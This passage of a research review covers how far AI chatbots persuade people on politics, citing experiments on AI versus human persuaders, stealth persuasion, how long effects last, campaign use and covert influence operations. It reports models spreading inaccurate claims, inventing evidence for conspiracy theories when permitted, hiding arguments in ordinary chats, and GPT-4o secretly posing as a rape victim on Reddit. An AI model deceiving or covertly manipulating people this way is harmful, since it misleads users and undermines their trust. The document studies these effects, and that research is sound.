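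The possibility that effects accumulate slowly is harder to dismiss. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points within four years of its launch. This implied a persuasion rate of 3% to 28%, depending on how they measured the audience. Broockman and Kalla later paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month. This changed some of their beliefs and attitudes, but most of them returned to Fox and the changes largely faded. Years of one-sided news can therefore probably persuade people more than a single advertisement, at least while they keep watching, but nobody has measured by experiment how much more.

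Finally, messages can change policy through officials without persuading the public. In 1981 Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues studied a television investigation into fraud in home health care. Both the public and government policymakers came to see the problem as more important, but the policy changes that followed came from journalists working directly with congressional staff and had little to do with public opinion. Eady and colleagues note that a foreign operation can also succeed by provoking a reaction inside the target country, even if its posts persuade no one. The Russian posts of 2016 led to years of investigations and arguments about whether the election had been fair. Researchers can't easily run experiments on such reactions because they depend on the decisions of a few politicians and journalists.

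## How far AI conversations move people, and for how long

A leaflet or an advertisement gives everyone the same message, but an AI chatbot can answer each person's objections. To find out how much this adds, researchers ask people to chat with a model that argues for a particular view. This is overt persuasion, because the model argues openly. In stealth persuasion, the model includes its argument in conversations about other subjects without making its aim obvious.

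The first results suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. But many of those comparisons used single messages by GPT-3 or GPT-4. Later experiments, with newer models and longer conversations, found AI clearly more persuasive.

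### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations in which AI models and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people.

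In three of the four experiments, participants first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again.

A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject instead, which shows how much people's answers change when nobody argues with them. If people who started with the same views average 50 after a neutral chat and 63 after a persuasive one, the effect is 13 points. Below, "points" refers to this scale and "percentage points" to shares of people.

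On average, AI moved people by about 13 points, which was more than any group of humans managed:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Did best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Had the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
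| 56 elite debaters | Did about eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their results did not improve significantly.

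The table's figure for the coached debaters compares them with AI in their own experiment, while the other leads use AI's average across three experiments. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human groups. Some people would have answered differently the second time anyway, so AI did not cause all of these changes.

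### Policies, candidates and campaign advertisements

Few campaigns can send a champion debater to every voter, so advertising is a more practical comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should pay lower, in-state college fees. The video, which lasted 30–60 seconds, raised Americans' support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four AI models raised it by 20.3. When the message argued against a higher minimum wage, AI's effect was 13.6 percentage points and the advertisement's was 5.9, though the advertisement's figure was adapted from an earlier experiment. The paper reporting that experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), had found no clear difference between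 an older chatbot and a video on immigration.

Both videos had much larger effects than the 2016 presidential advertisements, which moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Those advertisements were about two famous candidates, whereas the videos were about single policies. Comparing AI's effect on a policy with an advertisement's effect on a candidate would therefore greatly exaggerate AI's advantage. When AI and a video addressed the same policy, AI was about one and a half times as effective in one case and a little over twice as effective in the other.

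In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the models argue against each participant's existing view. Everyone received the message and nobody already agreed with it, so the effect is also the persuasion rate. The rate ranged from about 12% for Grok 4 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The field experiments on ballot measures implied roughly 6%, but Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately, while campaigns usually had to wait longer for a result.

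AI has also moved voters' views of candidates, though by less. In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, 2,306 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that this moved support by 2–3 points. The effect was larger on people who started out against the candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

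In the same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. As in campaign research, voters were harder to persuade about candidates than about a ballot measure. AI seems to be more persuasive than campaigns are, but limited by the same obstacles.

### Why AI had the advantage

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. This allowed the models to fit about 37 checkable factual claims into each conversation.

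Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether speed and length mattered by holding some of the models to human limits on both. These models waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 55 words. They made only about 12 claims per conversation, and AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The limits reduced everything a model could write, including sympathy and flattery, so this test alone can't show that the claims were responsible. But participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well understood they felt fell by only about half as much. Across 13 sets of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

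More claims might persuade more people because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 54%, or 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that they made fewer than five in total. The coached debaters were still as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Human persuaders may get more out of each claim, but they type too slowly to benefit from it.

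An earlier, larger study had already suggested that claims matter. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Strategies that campaigners have used successfully face to face, such as asking people about their own experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

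The same study compared other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time, with open models | 2.3 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one of the same size | 3.5 |

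Tailoring arguments to each person's profile added the least, though many people fear that AI will persuade this way. The third method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which reply would work best. It made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a group without much money could use this method. The best combination of all the methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

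The *Science* study also found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A few months earlier, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on a generic message. The *Science* study's much larger sample may explain why it detected a difference.

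Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on the advice to use more facts. They gave their models the same instruction to concentrate on information, and it did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that used more sources and statistics were no more persuasive, while those that urged people to do something were. This doesn't directly contradict the other two studies, because Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominent the sources and statistics were instead of counting claims.

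### Whether the claims have to be true

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Fact-checking in the *Science* study rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive settings produced a smaller share of accurate claims. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up produced more falsehoods but persuaded no better. The most likely explanation is that models make more mistakes when they generate more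 factual claims.

The researchers told the models in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments to stick to facts. The models still made inaccurate claims, and made more of them when they argued for right-wing candidates, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because most of the facts are on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects. The study compared belief before and after the conversation and had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind had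 found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing against the theories hardly changed, at 11.0 points, but its effect when arguing for them fell to 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real case for it and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. This fits the finding that people respond to true and false claims alike. A false theory has few true facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent evidence has less to present. It could still persuade some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

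The researchers also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16–23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore limit this kind of persuasion, although people who run a model on their own computers could remove the limits.

### Where attitudes and actions come apart

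A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

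In both experiments, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it most, by 23.7 points. However, the first experiment had only 15 versions and the second only eight, and those eight differed little in how many signatures they gained, so a moderate relationship between changing attitudes and getting signatures could have gone undetected.

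The models changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Campaign researchers call the first effect conversion and the second activation. A study that measured only opinions would miss most of the activation.

In the fourth experiment in the contest with human persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat. AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Much of its advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. The canvassers, however, had to type their appeals. Giving away part of an unexpected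 pound is also an easy decision, so the result is good evidence that AI can prompt a small action but weak evidence about votes or large donations.

With conspiracy theories, too, a change in belief did not always bring a matching change in willingness to act. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share rose by less than 9 percentage points, and the true increase could be zero. Yet these two models had changed private belief at least as much when they promoted the theories as when they argued against them. People may be more careful about what they say in public because a false post could embarrass them. The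 posts were never published, so the experiment measured only intentions.

### How long the effects last

Most of AI's effect on political opinions disappears within months. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on opinions of American candidates remained after one month. In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. They compared the effects among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions a third time:

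| Persuader | Effect at first (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI therefore kept about a seventh of its effect, while the human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants did not answer. But some of the change was probably genuine, because people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for so long.

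The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the people who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to canvassers gave detectably more than the control group. This matters more to campaigns that need people to act months later than to those that need a single signature or donation, which they can collect at the end of the conversation.

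Some effects last longer. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used AI to argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The participants' belief weakened, and the reduction was undiminished two months later. One possible reason is that people rarely hear anything new about the moon landings, whereas they constantly hear about taxes and immigration. If so, AI's effects should fade fastest on the subjects that campaigns fight over. None of these follow-ups tested whether further conversations on the same subject would restore the effect or add to it.

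### What these experiments can't show

The researchers paid their participants, who had agreed to take part and gave the conversation their attention for several minutes. Many of the people a campaign wants to reach would not do this. In an early version of the *Science* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) warn that long conversations full of facts persuade best but may be the hardest to have outside a paid survey.

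Participants also mostly heard only one side, whereas in an election a rival could send its own chatbot to the same voters. The closest test of this came at the end of the conspiracy experiments, when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims participants had just heard. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few political opponents could match that correction, because it came immediately and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. Still, the result shows that a large effect from a one-sided conversation can disappear as soon as someone answers it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a lesson beforehand may also help.

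The conditions of the contest with human persuaders also suited AI. Everyone communicated by text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept them from secretly using AI, but also ruled out the kind of script a campaign worker would have. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a colleague might do better, and the voters Lazarsfeld studied in 1940 often credited people they knew with changing their minds. Nobody has yet compared AI with persuaders people already know.

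## From one conversation to a whole population

An estimate for a whole country has to allow for the people who never talk to the AI, and for those who soon hear the opposite from somebody else. A simple formula does this:

population shift ≈ share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts − what rival messages undo

The share reached is the proportion of the population who receive the message, so someone who ignores a text or scrolls past an advertisement doesn't count. The effect on those reached is how much the message changes them on average. The share that lasts is the proportion of that effect that remains on the date that matters, such as election day. The last term is the total effect of rival messages, averaged over the whole population. It includes any people they win back and any others they move the opposite way.

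### If 2% of adults had one overt conversation

Suppose that 2% of a country's adults each have one openly persuasive conversation with an AI, and that no rival replies. If the conversation moves them by 12.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, as it did the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues later recontacted, the average for the whole population moves by 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points. Among those participants, only 1.9 points remained five to ten months later, which would leave a population shift of about 0.04 points.

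The 12.9 points come from an experiment, but the 2% is an assumption. The formula also assumes these people would respond like paid participants. People who agree to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot may already support the campaign, in which case the campaign has less to gain from them.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out the opinions people pass on to others. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, the message about voting produced nearly five extra voters through close friends for every one it produced directly. If opinions from AI conversations spread in the same proportion, the immediate shift would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.26. But that message only encouraged people to vote, and a friend's example may do much less to change someone's mind about a policy.

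### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Hiding arguments in an assistant that people already use would let a persuader reach them without inviting them to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over eight weeks. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot built to argue against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

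The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single overt conversation by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure, for the stealth effect, is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The true effect could therefore be zero, or two or three times the estimate, which would still be much smaller than the effect of the overt conversation.

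A persuader seems to gain little by hiding the aim. In the experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than without the warning. An AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. Only removing its facts and reasoned arguments clearly weakened the AI's effect.

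A stealth chatbot can present facts about a policy only when the policy comes up, which is unlikely when someone wants help with a recipe. So the participants may have heard few arguments, which would explain the small effect even if they didn't resist persuasion. If one user in ten raised the policy, for example, an average effect of 1 percentage point across the group would mean 10 points among those who did. The effects of arguments from the first weeks also had time to fade, whereas the overt conversation came at the end. Fading alone can't explain so large a gap, because in the *Science* study of 19 models, more than a third of the effect of an overt conversation remained after a month.

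If 40% of adults use an assistant with this stealth effect, support for the policy changes by 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.26 points from overt conversations, which is movement in an average rating. A fairer comparison is with the 21 percentage points that Velez and colleagues measured for an overt conversation. If 2% of adults had such a conversation, support would change by 0.42 percentage points, about as much as in the stealth case. The match is only rough, because the stealth case's total effect is nearly twice as large when measured in standard deviations.

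Even 0.4 percentage points is probably too high for a campaign trying to move everyone in one direction. The stealth chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A real campaign would gain converts only among its opponents. If half the population already agreed with it, the shift would be about 0.2 points. The figure for overt conversations presumably needs the same correction.

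### What the stealth experiment leaves open

The result covers one economic policy. Campaign research suggests that people are easier to persuade about subjects they know little about, and some subjects, such as shopping, also come up more often. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that companies have a growing financial incentive to build advertising into conversations with AI. A shopper who asks an assistant what to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation.

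Stronger models might bring up a subject more naturally or make better use of each opportunity. But doubling the stealth effect would still move people by only 2 percentage points.

Longer use could have a larger effect. If every eight weeks added another percentage point, the effect on users would reach 6.5 points in a year, and with 40% of adults using the assistant, support among all adults would change by 2.6 points. If old arguments faded as quickly as new ones arrived, the effect on users would never get far above 1 point. An eight-week experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The effect of Fox News on voting is a reason not to dismiss slow accumulation, though Fox viewers heard about politics constantly.

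Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion, which an assistant with a political leaning might cause without anyone telling it to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing people who talked to a model without such instructions with people who had no conversation. Those who talked to the model did not move detectably towards its position, and the result ruled out any effect large enough to matter by a threshold set in advance. The model clearly persuaded people when it was told to argue a side. These findings are reassuring about ordinary conversations, but they don't cover years of use by people who have come to trust an assistant.

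### Changing the assumptions

The table varies the assumptions one or two at a time, with no rival messages. The overt cases use the 0 to 100 scale, and the stealth cases use percentage points of support.

| Case | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Share that lasts | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, at once | 2% | 12.9 | 100% | 0.26 |
| Overt, after 5–10 months | 2% | 12.9 | about 15% | 0.04 |
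| Overt, twice as persuasive, after 5–10 months | 2% | 25.8 | about 15% | 0.08 |
| Overt, ten times the reach, after a month | 20% | 12.9 | about 40% | 1.0 |
| Overt, ten times the reach, after 5–10 months | 20% | 12.9 | about 15% | 0.4 |
| Overt, every adult, after 5–10 months | 100% | 12.9 | about 15% | 1.9 |
| Stealth, at the end of eight weeks | 40% | 1 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Stealth, twice the users | 80% | 1 | 100% | 0.8 |
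| Stealth, three times as persuasive | 40% | 3 | 100% | 1.2 |

The finding that 40% of the effect lasts for a month comes from the *Science* study, which used different models and issues, so it may not apply to a conversation with a 12.9-point effect.

Even if every adult in the country had the overt conversation and nobody countered it, the average would be only about 2 points higher some months later. A large and lasting shift therefore needs more than one conversation, such as regular repetition, a subject on which effects don't fade, or people who act immediately.

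The effect of rival messages is the hardest term to estimate. If an opponent's chatbot were equally persuasive, it would undo half of the shift by reaching half as many people, and all of it by reaching the same number. The best evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, whose correction more than reversed the effect of a false case for a conspiracy theory. But they could send the correction to exactly the people who had been misled, whereas an election rival usually won't know who those people are.

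### Getting people to listen

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure acceptance, since they arrange for participants to receive the message.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and four co-authors tried to estimate the cost of both steps. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. To try to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside an ordinary survey, the researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering nothing and then $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the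 cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded | People it could persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw it |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, if all its American users took part |
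| Video advertisement on YouTube | None | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation. That is less than half the 2% assumed above. The 57,000 people who might be persuaded are 0.04% of the 130 million who would have to see the advertisement.

The apparent saving from using AI depends heavily on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment. Chen, Kalla and their co-authors asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, to be cautious about the video. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although the people it reached through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. At 14%, the video costs about $7 per person persuaded and could persuade about 294,000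 people in a month. According to Chen and colleagues, newer models persuade one and a half to two times as well as campaign videos, which would not be enough to make up the difference.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a brilliant one that doesn't. The AI results fit this argument. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's immediate effect was less than twice that of the humans, while the share of people reached in the examples here ranges from 0.9% to 40%, more than a fortyfold difference.

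The long conversations that persuade best reach fewer people, though, because fewer will agree to have them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one.

AI can do well in the few places where people ask others to argue with them. One is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to reply there. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that GPT-4o changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. In some replies it posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and the experiment caused an outcry. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey. But these people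 had come to the forum for an argument, so the researchers did not have to get their attention.

### The American midterm elections of 2026

American campaigns used AI mostly to make advertisements. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements that used AI. By the end of the midterms, campaigns had spent $187 million promoting such advertisements, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of them (Deck, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

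These sums are little evidence of how persuasive AI is. A video made with AI reaches viewers the same way as any other campaign video and can't answer their objections. Research on ordinary advertising, where effects are less than a percentage point, is therefore a better guide to the video's likely effect than the experiments with chatbots.

Text messages come closer to those experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

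If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied all moved by 12.9 points, the average among all targeted voters would rise by about 0.2 points. If only those who stayed engaged moved that far, it would rise by 0.02 to 0.04 points. To get replies from 1.7% of the population, a campaign would have to text the whole country.

Campaigns are also trying to influence what voters' own chatbots tell them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this (Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). Haines leads the team that built a tool to do this, so he has a reason to think it matters. The method does avoid the problem of getting voters' attention, because a voter who asks about a candidate wants an answer. But Haines was talking about what chatbots write, and a campaign would still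 need to know whether voters act on it.

Tadepalli argues that the election result counts against AI persuasion. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising, so if it had changed minds late in the campaign, they should have beaten their polls. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four percentage points in key races. This is decent evidence against a late Republican swing of several points. It can't rule out a small one, because polls miss for other reasons, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements. It also can't show whether the advertisements persuaded voters earlier, because the polls would already have reflected that.

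### Covert influence operations

Governments also use AI to influence people in countries they are not at war with. The companies that make the models have published the most detailed evidence, because they can see what an operator types. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation whose accounts the company had banned.

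The Russians ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

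Earlier operations had mostly failed to find an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had even used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But his examples are out of date, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

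AI probably contributed little to that score. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, although they also used it to forge leaked documents. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to produce campaign material, and the local researchers wrote much of what the think tank published. The Breakout Scale measures spread, so a high score doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

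OpenAI found that the old method of placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An editor who accepts an article gives the operator an audience that already trusts the publication. The operators also told their superiors that one of their stories had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had reason to exaggerate, but if they were right, a survey of public opinion would miss this kind of influence on officials.

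In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One produced comments and images blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who criticise them. It can also report only on operators it catches using its models, and more careful ones may run models on their own computers.

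The British government's AI Security Institute likewise warns in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that reported cases of AI being used for influence don't show how effective it is. These cases include extremists using AI to expand recruitment and state-linked workers using it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. The institute's own evidence on effectiveness comes from dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, but these are mostly experiments that leave out the problem of reaching people.

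### Why large effects have not appeared

The simplest explanation is that there are none. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will stay difficult. It expects AI to matter more by making it cheaper for weaker groups to produce material and monitor people, and by letting governments that control AI build their preferred narratives into it. The stealth experiment's results and the low reply rate to campaign texts support the first part of this prediction. The reach of campaigns so far also supports it, because at that reach even a very persuasive chatbot would move a population's opinion by a fraction of a point.

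The other explanation is that effects exist but are hard to detect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it can't pick up a shift of 0.4 points. Detecting that shift reliably by comparing two randomly chosen groups would take roughly 250,000 people in each, if support was near 50% and nobody had measured their earlier views. If a large part of the population used the same biased assistant, there might be no unaffected group to compare them with, which is also why the effect of Nazi schooling is so hard to isolate. And an operation that persuaded a few hundred officials or extremists could matter a great deal without changing any national average.

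Linch thinks experiments may understate what current models can do, partly because researchers can't ethically let the models lie or manipulate people as a criminal would. But he gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's.

Both explanations can be right, because they concern effects of different sizes. A shift of half a point could be too hard to detect, but polls would pick up a shift of 10 points across a country, even if nobody could say what had caused it. There is no sign that AI has caused a shift that large in peacetime politics. Smaller effects remain uncertain, and the companies that run the assistants are best placed to measure them. With users' consent, they could randomly vary what an assistant tells hundreds of thousands of people over a year, much as Meta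 varied what its users saw in 2020. They could then let independent researchers publish the results.

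## AI-made material aimed at morale in war

The AI experiments and campaigns covered so far dealt with opinions about policies and candidates. In a war, people also make AI content to frighten the enemy's population, persuade soldiers to surrender, start a revolt or keep up spirits at home. Its effect depends on how many people see it, how many of them believe it, and whether their morale then changes, in attitude or conduct. View counts are easy to find, but evidence on belief is patchy, and hardly anyone has measured whether a particular fake changed morale.

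### The fake surrender of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video appeared in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was a deepfake, a recording in which software makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. Hackers had put it on the website of Segodnya, a Ukrainian tabloid, according to The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president*. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that they also added a summary to the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24.

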